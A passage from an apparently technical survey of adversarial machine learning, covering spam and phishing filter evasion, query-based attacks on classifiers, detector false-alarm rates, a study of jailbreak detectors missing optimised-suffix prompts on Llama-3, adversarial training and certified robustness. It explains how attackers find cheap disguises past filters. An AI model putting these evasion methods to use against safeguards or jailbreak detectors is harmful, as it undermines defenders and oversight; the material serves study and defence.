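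An attacker who disguises a malicious file usually changes only some of its features. In an ensemble of decision trees, those that rely on the changed features then vote "benign", while the rest still vote "malicious". Smutz and Stavrou found that giving each classifier a different random subset of the features was the most important condition for detecting evasion from this disagreement.

The trees agreed strongly on the vast majority of more than 100,000 documents from a real network. Most evasion attempts were classified as uncertain, including those from nine attack scenarios in two earlier studies. In some of these scenarios, the attacker knew PDFrate's features, training data and type of classifier. But the attackers had designed their files to beat the original PDFrate, which had no "uncertain" verdict, so they had no reason to seek agreement among the trees.

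Disagreement among an ensemble's members measures how unreliable a prediction is, not whether the input was manipulated. The members can disagree about an honest document because its format is unfamiliar, and they can agree that a malicious document is benign if it is thoroughly disguised.

### A hidden variable for the attack

To obtain a probability of manipulation, a defender can include manipulation in the model of the data. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011), in *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments*, proposed such a model and used it to build classifiers for spam and for biometric identity checks. A later version, in Biggio, Fumera and Roli's *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), gives each input a hidden variable T, which is 1 if an attacker has manipulated the input and 0 otherwise. (They call it A, a letter that already stands for an attack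 here.) For each class y, the inputs are then a mixture:

P(x | y) = P(x | y, T = 1) P(T = 1 | y) + P(x | y, T = 0) P(T = 0 | y)

The defender can estimate the unaltered part, P(x | y, T = 0), from clean data. The other part requires an assumption about what attacks produce. If no formula is available, the 2014 paper recommends simulating attacks and using the results as a sample. The model needs a distribution of attacks and the share of inputs that attackers alter, but not the attacker's costs or beliefs, from which ACRA derives its forecast.

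In the running example, a defender with little idea of what the spammer will do could treat all seven ways of adding some of the words A, B and C to m as equally likely. Under this model of the attack, the probability that the message with all three words was manipulated still depends on how often spammers disguise their messages. It is 98% if they disguise half of them, 46% if they disguise 1%, and 8% if they disguise 0.1%. (These figures assume that half of all mail is spam and count only m as a possible original.)

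### Why most alarms can be false

The frequency of attacks matters just as much for a detector that gives only a yes-or-no answer. Suppose that attackers manipulate 1 input in 10,000, and that a detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Out of a million inputs, 100 are manipulated, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 unaltered inputs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

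With p for the share of inputs that attackers manipulate, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

| Share of inputs manipulated | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
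| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) concluded from this effect that the false alarm rate limits the performance of intrusion detectors. In the last row, catching every attack would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.01%.

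An alarm still raises the probability of manipulation about 94-fold. That may justify checking the input further, but it seldom justifies blocking it.

Published tests often don't show how many of a detector's alarms would be false when attacks are rare. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests its detector on equal numbers of clean and altered images, with a target of flagging only 2% of the clean ones. If a detector met that target and caught every altered image, 98% of its alarms in this test would be correct, but only 0.5% would be correct if attackers altered 1 image in 10,000. A test set that contains only altered inputs cannot reveal false alarms, a flaw that *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) found in the evaluation of an earlier detector.

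The likelihood of an attack, p, is also uncertain and can change while a detector is running, as Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) warn in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*. The detector itself can cause the change. If half the attackers give up, the share of real alarms in the example falls from 0.94% to 0.47%, although the defender is better off. If they instead send ten times as many attempts, it rises to 8.7%. They may also find alterations that the detector misses, in which case D falls as p rises. A defender who watches only the number of alarms cannot easily tell these responses apart.

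### Recent tests

Detector tests differ in how much the attacker knows. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) distinguishes an attacker with limited knowledge, who knows the classifier but not the detector, from one with perfect knowledge, who knows both. Tehabsim and colleagues assumed an even weaker attacker, who sends published jailbreaks without adapting them to the detector.

Even so, when Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless prompts, the detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but MTK then missed nearly all prompts from some attacks. On Llama-3, it caught only 0.2% of prompts with an optimised suffix, even though a randomly chosen one scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 92%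 of the time. Their scores fell just short of the threshold. With a target of 1% false alarms, none of the detectors that examine a model's internal workings caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families.

Early detectors often did well against fixed attacks but failed once attackers took them into account. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) therefore designed a separate attack against each detector they tested, using full knowledge of how it worked. They also built their own detector, which adds a second network, the verifier, to the image classifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the true label of images altered to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer.

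The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector, for three standard image collections:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence in its answer | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, a score based on all the classifier's outputs | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
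| Distance from normal internal activity | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic classifier applied to internal activity | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The verifier rejected slightly more than 5% of clean images. Its advantage came mainly from the simulated attacks in its training. Leaving them out raised the share of attacks that got through on CIFAR-10 from 53.8% to 99.8%. The protection was largely specific to the kind of attack used in training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried an attack that limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. It got past the verifier about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 37.6% of the time on STL-10.

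### Is detection easier than classification?

It seems easier to detect that an input has been tampered with than to work out what it originally was. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that this advantage is limited. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a clean input x up to distance ε if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within ε of x. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a detector can't succeed by rejecting everything.

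From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to distance ε/2. Given an input x′, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.
3. If there is none, guess.

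Suppose the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x′. The search in step 2 must find an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input, but that input is also at most ε/2 from x′ and therefore at most ε from x. The detector is robust up to ε, so any input it accepts within that distance of x has the correct label.

For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line, x is at 0, and ε is 2. If the attacker moves x to 1, the search covers the points from 0 to 2, where every accepted point has the correct label. If the attacker moves x to 1.5, the search extends to 2.5, and accepted points beyond 2 may have the wrong label.

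Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors cannot turn 000 into 111. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to the received bits.

If the detector is wrong on a share α of clean inputs and is not robust up to ε on a share β, the new classifier is wrong on at most α of clean inputs and is not robust up to ε/2 on at most β. The result holds for any metric, and the proof uses the triangle inequality. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if any input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. It may reject more clean inputs than the original classifier got wrong.

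Both constructions are far too slow to use on neural networks, because nobody knows how to search the surrounding inputs efficiently. But they need no additional training data. Tramèr argues that data, rather than computing power, seems to limit the robustness of current classifiers, so even a slow classifier with much greater robustness would be a surprise. He admits that this is not proven.

The theorem therefore provides a way to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. One published detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had claimed results that implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks.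 Where researchers had mathematically proved the robustness of detectors and classifiers, the figures matched the theorem to within about two percentage points.

The verifier built by Vashagh and Razavi-Far passes this check. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%. By this estimate, the verifier has a robust accuracy of about 30% on CIFAR-10 at 8 brightness levels, which implies that a classifier could reach about 30% at 4 levels. Classifiers had already reached about 79% at 4 levels by 2021, so the result is believable, but it does not show that detection is an easier way to achieve robustness.

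The theorem does not rule out useful detectors. It allows detection to work at twice the distance of classification, and it concerns only the worst attack within that distance, so a detector may still catch most attackers who use other attacks. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a spammer who can only add words, because it relies on a distance that is the same in both directions, and this spammer can change m into m with A but not the reverse.

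## How close do real attackers come to the optimal attack?

Tramèr's theorem and the game models both concern the best attack available, so their practical importance depends on whether attackers find it. An attacker may miss it by knowing too little about the filter, or by knowing enough but using that knowledge badly. Theory can show how much missing knowledge weakens an attack, but finding out how well people use what they know requires experiments and studies of real attacks.

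### Finding a cheap disguise by trial and error

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called Dalvi and colleagues' assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can learn more only by submitting other messages and seeing the verdicts. Sending anything other than the ideal sales pitch has a cost. The benchmark is the cost of the minimum cost camouflage, which they call the minimal adversarial cost (MAC).

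A family of filters is k-learnable if some method always finds an accepted message whose adversarial cost is at most k times the MAC. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description, which rules out trying every combination of words. The attacker needs only one such message and doesn't have to reconstruct the filter.

Some filters resist every such attacker. If a filter accepts only two messages and the attacker starts with the one less useful to them, they can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. But that filter would block almost all legitimate mail.

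Linear filters, including naive Bayes, are much easier to attack. Lowd and Meek first consider features that can take any value, with a fixed cost per unit of change. They prove that such filters are (1 + ε)-learnable, meaning the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. The attacker changes the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the verdict changes, which gives a point near the boundary. From there, the attacker measures how far each other feature must move to change the verdict again. A feature that needs only a small move has a large weight.

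The cheapest disguise then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose the attacker has to lower the score by 12. A feature with weight 3 and a cost of 1 per unit does this for 4, while a feature with weight 4 and a cost of 2 per unit does it for 6. (In Brückner and Scheffer's model, where the cost grows with the square of the distance, the best attack spreads the change over many features.)

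Features that record only whether a word is present make the problem harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can always get a message past the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from an accepted message, then undoes unnecessary changes and replaces two changes with one wherever the result still passes, until neither step is possible.

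Suppose the search stopped at ten changes although four others would have been enough. The strongest of the four must provide at least a quarter of the required drop in score. Any nine of the ten fall short of the required drop, so the two weakest of the ten together provide less than a quarter of it. The attacker could therefore have replaced those two with the strongest of the four, so the search would not have stopped.

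### How many queries does it take?

Lowd and Meek tested the word-based method on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They set the filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, and simulated attackers who could change only ordinary English words. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list:

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
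|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The cost was never more than 1.5 times the minimum. This excludes the runs in which the attacker found no single word that changed the classification (16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy). Lowd and Meek expected that an attacker could usually solve this by starting from a different pair of messages.

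An attacker who knows nothing about the weights therefore loses little if queries are free. In the running example, paying 17% more for the disguise lowers the spammer's profit from 18 to about 17.7.

Secrecy protects the filter only as long as queries are limited. A spammer who can send one test message per second can finish a search of 261,000 queries in about three days. At 100 queries per day, the same search takes more than seven years, and the operator will have retrained the filter many times by then. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help an attacker against a later version.

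They designed their method to be easy to analyse, and an attacker who knows more about the field needs far fewer queries. NIST puts the number for recent techniques at under 1,000, but that may be too low for commercial services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query attacks on image classifiers are less effective against real cloud services than research papers suggest, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in earlier tests.

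A limit on each account does not stop an attacker with many accounts. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three competing laboratories, which used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. The laboratories were copying the models' abilities rather than trying to evade a filter, but the case shows the scale an organised group can reach. At 670 exchanges per account, the median attack on naive Bayes with the full dictionary would need about 390 accounts.

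### When the filter declines to answer

A filter can also withhold some verdicts, for example by sending uncertain cases to manual review. Smutz and Stavrou's PDF detector does something similar when it returns "uncertain". Gaikwad shows that the best verdicts to withhold depend on what the attacker already knows.

Suppose a fraud filter gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1, accepts those below a secret threshold, and may decline to answer 30% of the time. It could decline at random or whenever the score is close to the threshold.

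An attacker who knows the threshold wants approval for a transaction just below it. A filter that declines transactions near the threshold never approves it, but one that declines at random approves it 70% of the time, and the attacker can try again after a decline.

An attacker searching for the threshold learns nothing about its location from a random refusal, but can tell from a refusal near the threshold that it is close. In the worst case, the number of queries needed to reconstruct the classifier with an error of ε grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε if refusals are random, but only to log(1/ε) if they occur near the threshold. For an error of 1%, 1/ε is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 5.

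This disadvantage often disappears. With a single risk score, an attacker can use ordinary verdicts to find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Gaikwad notes that the two rates also match for linear classifiers on many well-behaved data distributions. In those cases, declining to classify inputs near the boundary reveals little more, because the attacker could already learn the boundary quickly.

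Gaikwad also simulated an attacker who knew the boundary and had 50 queries per trial. The attacker always succeeded when the filter answered every query or declined 30% at random, and never succeeded when the filter declined queries near the boundary. But "near" was defined broadly enough to include 90% of the test inputs. A real filter with that setting would send about nine in ten cases to review, so the simulation is of little use for judging the drawbacks of this protection at a realistic review rate.

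### Twenty attempts by hand

Lowd and Meek's attacker is a computer program that never gets tired or confused. *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion* (Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, 2016) studied how well people do at the same problem. Its 265 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, completed a total of 482 tasks.

In each task, a participant saw one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to rewrite it so that it passed a filter while staying close to the original. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that used 500 words and was about 91% accurate on ordinary test mail. Participants did not know how it worked. After each attempt, they learned whether the filter had blocked the email and, if not, how many points it had earned. They received $1 to $5 per task, depending on their best score.

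Ke and colleagues randomly varied the reliability of the filter's answers and the scoring rule. In some tasks the filter's answer was always accurate, while in others they reversed it with a probability of 10%. One scoring rule penalised every changed feature, and the other did not penalise replacing a word with a synonym or changing one or two of its letters.

| | Accurate answers | 10% of answers reversed |
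|---|---|---|
| Share of submissions blocked | 77% | 82% |
| Average score | 26.9 | 20.3 |
| Average score, every change penalised | 24.0 | 20.0 |
| Average score, substitutions not penalised | 30.1 | 20.6 |

For each task, Ke and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 10 for the worst submission to 100 for the best. Even with accurate answers, the average score was less than a fifth of the way from the worst to the best. They did not calculate the optimal attack, and the best submission may have fallen short of it. The participants failed to pass the filter more than three times out of four, while an attacker who knew the filter would have passed it on the first attempt.

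The reversed answers had a larger effect than the rise from 77% to 82% suggests, because reversals also let through some emails that the filter would have blocked. If participants had written the same emails in both conditions, the share blocked would have fallen to about 72%. It reached 82%, so the filter must have classified about 90% of their emails as spam before any reversals. False feedback made participants write worse disguises, and the effect lasted. After a reversed answer, the odds that the filter would block the next submission were more than 20 times as high, and each earlier reversal multiplied the odds by about 1.5.

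The noise would hinder a program less if it submitted every version three times and took the majority answer, which would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. This would roughly triple the number of queries. The noise also harms the defender, since reversing 10% of the answers means blocking about one in ten of the legitimate messages that the filter would otherwise deliver. The theory of randomised classifiers covers better ways to randomise.

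The participants also made different kinds of changes from those in the models. Synonyms made up less than 3% of their edits, while substitutions of one or two letters made up more than 45%. Some of these substitutions were word replacements in which the two words happened to differ by only a letter or two, but more than 22% of the two-letter substitutions produced strings that are not in the dictionary. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer could use synonyms but never misspelled anything.

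Participants' effort also varied with their results. When an attempt scored higher than the one before, they spent longer on the next attempt and did better. After the filter blocked several attempts in a row, they spent less time, although they then had the most to learn. Emails were harder to disguise when the filter used a larger share of their words as features, so Ke and colleagues warned designers against discarding too many features.

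Since this behaviour has patterns, a defender can model it directly. Ke and colleagues trained a model on the participants' edits to predict which words a person would change next. In simulation, it produced average scores of 29.9 with accurate answers and 20.8 with reversed ones, close to the real figures. Adversarial risk analysis could use a model like this to forecast attacks, instead of assuming that the attacker optimises.

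However, the participants were not spammers. They had 20 attempts, a few dollars at stake and no previous experience with the filter, and they wrote every version by hand. Ke and colleagues assumed that real evasion is also largely manual. Professionals with better tools and more practice would probably do better, so the experiment is stronger evidence about how people search for a way past a filter than about how well criminals succeed.

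### Evidence from phishing

Phishing websites imitate a company's login page to steal passwords, and companies use image classifiers to detect the imitation. Most research attacks on such classifiers use gradients, which measure how much each small change to the input would alter the output. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a search for signs that criminals do the same. In a database of more than 1,600 AI failures, the search found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

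They then examined the records of a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages that resembled the sites of 40 frequently imitated organisations. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The rest were unlike anything in the training data. The 100 pages used simple tricks, such as blurred, cropped or missing logos, some of which phishers have used for decades.

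Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain how the phishers made these pages without asking them. Their sample also contains only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, whereas the detector would have confidently classified a near-perfect evasion as innocent. The study therefore shows that crude evasion is common, but it could easily have missed the most skilled attackers.

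In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by starting from pages that people had reported as phishing. They ran research detectors on 451,514 such pages from July 2021 to July 2023, then inspected 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. For the four that rely on logos, between 35% and 76% of the misses involved visible differences, such as a missing logo or a changed colour. Many of these may not have been attempts at evasion; for one detector, 19% of the misses were pages with an outdated logo.

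In the remaining cases the logo looked genuine, and most of the similarity scores were somewhat below the detection threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest that phishers may be learning to stay just under such thresholds. But the researchers had retrained the detectors themselves, so the phishers could not have tested their pages on those versions. Some genuine-looking logos will also score slightly too low by chance.

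Ji and colleagues also made their own altered logos and combined them with misspelled web addresses. A detector called Phishpedia caught 59% of the pages whose logos had computed changes that are hard to see and 53% of those with visible changes, compared with 68% of the pages with original logos. A phisher who uses simple visible tricks can therefore evade detection at least as often as one who computes tiny alterations.

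A phishing page has to fool its victim as well as the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed legitimate and phishing pages to 470 people. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector. Some of the evasive pages were real ones that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected, and people recognised these as phishing more often than they did the ordinary phishing pages.

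Yuan and colleagues also made their own evasive pages in four ways. Three of the four kinds fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing, which suggests that the phishers could have chosen better. The researchers' pages and the phishers' pages had evaded different detectors, though, so the comparison is indirect. The fourth kind contained typing errors, and people noticed those pages significantly more often. Ke and colleagues' participants favoured misspellings, which one of the two scoring rules did not penalise, but a real spammer might lose sales by using them.

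### Is a crude attack a bad attack?

In a 2021 contest organised by security companies, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same in a browser but evaded seven detectors. Contestants could not see inside the detectors, but they could make unlimited queries, each of which returned a probability for the page. Apruzzese and colleagues report that four teams achieved all 70 evasions, the most that even a perfectly informed attacker could have achieved, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners averaged fewer than five queries per evasion.

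The number of queries was a poor measure of effort. The winning team of two submitted its last entry on day 42, partly because it waited to see how others were doing. A single contestant finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The team that made 9,982 queries had probably automated the work and spent little time on it. Most models of optimal attack include a penalty for changing a message but leave out the effort of finding the right change.

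An attack that looks wasteful can be sensible once the cost of searching for a better one is included. In the running example, adding C as well as A and B lowers the spammer's profit by one unit. If it costs more than one unit to work out that two words are enough, the spammer does better to add all three without checking.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote a similar argument from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. He says the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not optimising an evasive example. He also asks why a company should prioritise such attacks when many that are more common already get through.

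In a 2023 presentation of the same work, Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences which stop only attackers with limited knowledge are valuable because those attackers are more common. That is a good reason to deploy such a defence, but it does not show how attackers will respond. For example, phishers who blur logos today may take more care once a detector stops blurred logos.

### Does AI bring ordinary attackers closer?

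The contest suggests that attacks are hard in large part because they take skill and time, and AI tools can reduce both. The phishing pages in the two field studies date from 2021 to 2023, before most criminals had access to capable AI assistants, so the crudeness of those pages is weak evidence about attackers in 2026.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that an automated attack succeeded more often when it used more computing power to examine more candidate changes at each step, but the gains were generally limited and diminished beyond a certain number of candidates. The study assumes that an attacker without access to gradients would search in a similar way by trial and error. If so, such an attacker could make up for some missing knowledge with more attempts.

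Those attempts still need feedback from the target. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers systems that look for intruders in network traffic, which outsiders usually cannot query. It repeats the observation that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade such systems, and argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are the most practical attack. AI-assisted attacks do not require gradients, so this evidence does not rule them out, but an AI system that receives no verdicts from the target has to guess, as a person would.

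AI may have more effect on which changes attackers choose. Ke and colleagues' participants rarely used synonyms, perhaps because misspelling a word is quicker than rephrasing a sentence. A language model can rephrase a whole email in seconds without spelling mistakes. A defender who estimated spammers' costs from their old habits would expect misspellings but receive fluent text. None of these studies measured how often criminals use AI this way, so the size of the shift is unknown. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's simple program, given unlimited queries, already came within 17% of the minimum cost in most of its completed runs. AI therefore has more room to reduce the number of queries and the labour than to improve the final disguise.

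## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who knows everything?

A defence that relies on attackers being clumsy or short of time gets weaker as their tools improve. A guarantee that holds against the best permitted attack, even when the attacker can see the finished classifier, does not weaken in this way, but it can require a lot of resources.

In the running example, a spammer who starts with m can add any combination of the words A, B and C, which gives eight versions. Delivery is worth 20 units and adding all three words costs only 3, so every version is profitable if the filter delivers it. Suppose the filter blocks every version except the one with all three words. A perfectly informed spammer will always send that version, so the filter stops none of this spam but still blocks legitimate senders of the other seven. The filter is guaranteed to stop the spam only if it blocks all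 eight versions.

With the word frequencies used earlier, a filter that does so stops about ten spam messages for each legitimate message it blocks. The guarantee is worthwhile if blocking a legitimate message is less than ten times as bad as delivering spam. In effect, the filter ignores the three words, because the spammer can add them at will. For plain m alone, the ratio is about 20 to 1, and it falls with each good word the spammer can add.

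### Training against the worst permitted change

An image has far too many possible alterations for a designer to list them and block each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead train a neural network on the alterations that harm it most. This is adversarial training, and its objective is:

Choose θ to minimise the average, over examples (x, y), of the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in S

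Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct class of input x, L for the loss, and S for the set of permitted changes. The attacker picks the change δ after the defender has fixed θ, and can pick a different δ for each input. The formula therefore describes a minimax defence against a perfectly informed attacker. For images, S usually contains every change that moves each pixel value by at most a small amount ε, such as 8 of 255 brightness levels.

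For a linear classifier, the worst permitted change is easy to find. Suppose "free" has a weight of 3 and "meeting" a weight of −4, and the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1. The best attack lowers "free" by 0.1 and raises "meeting" by 0.1, which reduces the score by 0.7.

A neural network's loss has many separate peaks, and an attacker who follows the slope upwards reaches a nearby peak that may not be the highest. Checking every possibility is hopeless. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving each of them fully up or fully down already gives 2³⁰⁷² combinations. Designers therefore approximate the inner maximum, usually by projected gradient descent:

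1. Start from a random point within the permitted set.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge, and return to step 2.

The network then trains on the altered image with the original label. If the search misses the worst change, the training loss is too low and the guarantee fails.

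Mądry and colleagues tested how often that might happen by running the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended at many peaks that were far apart but nearly the same height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack will find a much higher peak, but acknowledged that an isolated one could exist.

The conjecture has held up well for their own network. They reported an accuracy of 46% under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with a standard set of attacks, lists the network at 44.04%, so better attacks have lowered its accuracy by only about two percentage points. The failure to find a much stronger attack is evidence that none exists, but not proof.

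### Remembering every earlier attack

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) proposed a similar method a year before Mądry and colleagues, and it works with any learning algorithm. The defender trains a classifier, simulates the attacker's best change to each malicious example, and adds the altered examples to the training data. The defender then retrains and repeats these steps until the simulated attacker produces no new examples.

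The method keeps the original examples and all the earlier attacks in the training data, so the filter retains what it learned from them. In the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, by contrast, the spammer could return to words A and B because each new filter learned only from the latest mail.

Keeping them also provides a bound. When the process stops, the training data already contain the simulated attacker's best response to the final classifier for every malicious example. The training loss adds up the losses on these responses, on all the earlier attacks and on the original data, so

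loss under attack ≤ final training loss

Making the training loss small therefore also makes the loss under attack small, at least on the training examples. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the process always stops. In the experiments, it took 5 to 20 rounds.

The bound assumes that the simulated attacker is at least as good as the real one. For many kinds of classifier, finding the best attack is NP-hard, so a real attacker might find a better change than the simulation did. Li and colleagues use a local search that improves one feature at a time and restarts from random points, and they add a term to the bound for the probability that this search misses the best attack. The bound also assumes that the best attack is unique, which is false when B and C disguise a message as easily as A and B. Finally, the bound no longer holds if the defender removes some of the added examples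 to restore the balance between spam and legitimate mail.

An earlier method optimised the loss under attack more directly but could handle only 10 to 30 features. On email data with 30 features, retraining did nearly as well in much less time. Adversarial training of neural networks generates new attacks at every step instead of storing them, and it doesn't use the stopping rule, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

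### A certificate for a single input

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on finding the best attack. The defender takes any classifier f, adds random noise to the input many times, and returns the class that f chooses most often. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change smaller than

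R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the probability that f chooses the most common class for a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the next most common class. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 can change one value by about 163 of 255 brightness levels, or 100 values by about 16 levels each.

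The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one, where f's answers have not changed. With two classes, the worst possible f has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. If the attacker moves the image a distance d, the probability of the original class then falls from p_A to

Φ[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ]

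In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the probability from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. The probability falls no faster for any other f that starts with the same probabilities. The attacker may know f, the noise level and the whole method, because the proof doesn't depend on any of them being secret.

This also helps a defender who doesn't know whether a received image has been altered. The defender can calculate the radius around the received image. If the original lies within that radius, the classifier gives both images the same answer. The defender doesn't need to model the attacker or estimate the probability of manipulation.

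In practice, the defender cannot calculate p_A exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 1.91. A hundred times as much computation therefore increases the largest possible radius by only about half.

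More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail that the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images with a correct, certified answer | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
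| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

### Changes that a certificate does not cover

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed without knowing more about f. For any change larger than the radius, some classifier with the same probabilities gives a different prediction. If f is linear, some change just outside the radius alters the prediction.

Some changes that people can hardly see fall far outside the guaranteed radius. In the standard ImageNet test, an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4 of 255 levels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by 4 levels moves the image a distance of about 6.1, more than nine times the radius in the example. Shifting an image sideways by a few pixels can move it even further, although the picture looks the same.

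For a filter that records which words occur, adding one word moves a message a distance of 1, so a certificate with a radius of 0.64 would not cover even one added word. A spam filter needs a certificate that covers the changes spammers use, and Gaussian noise does not provide one.

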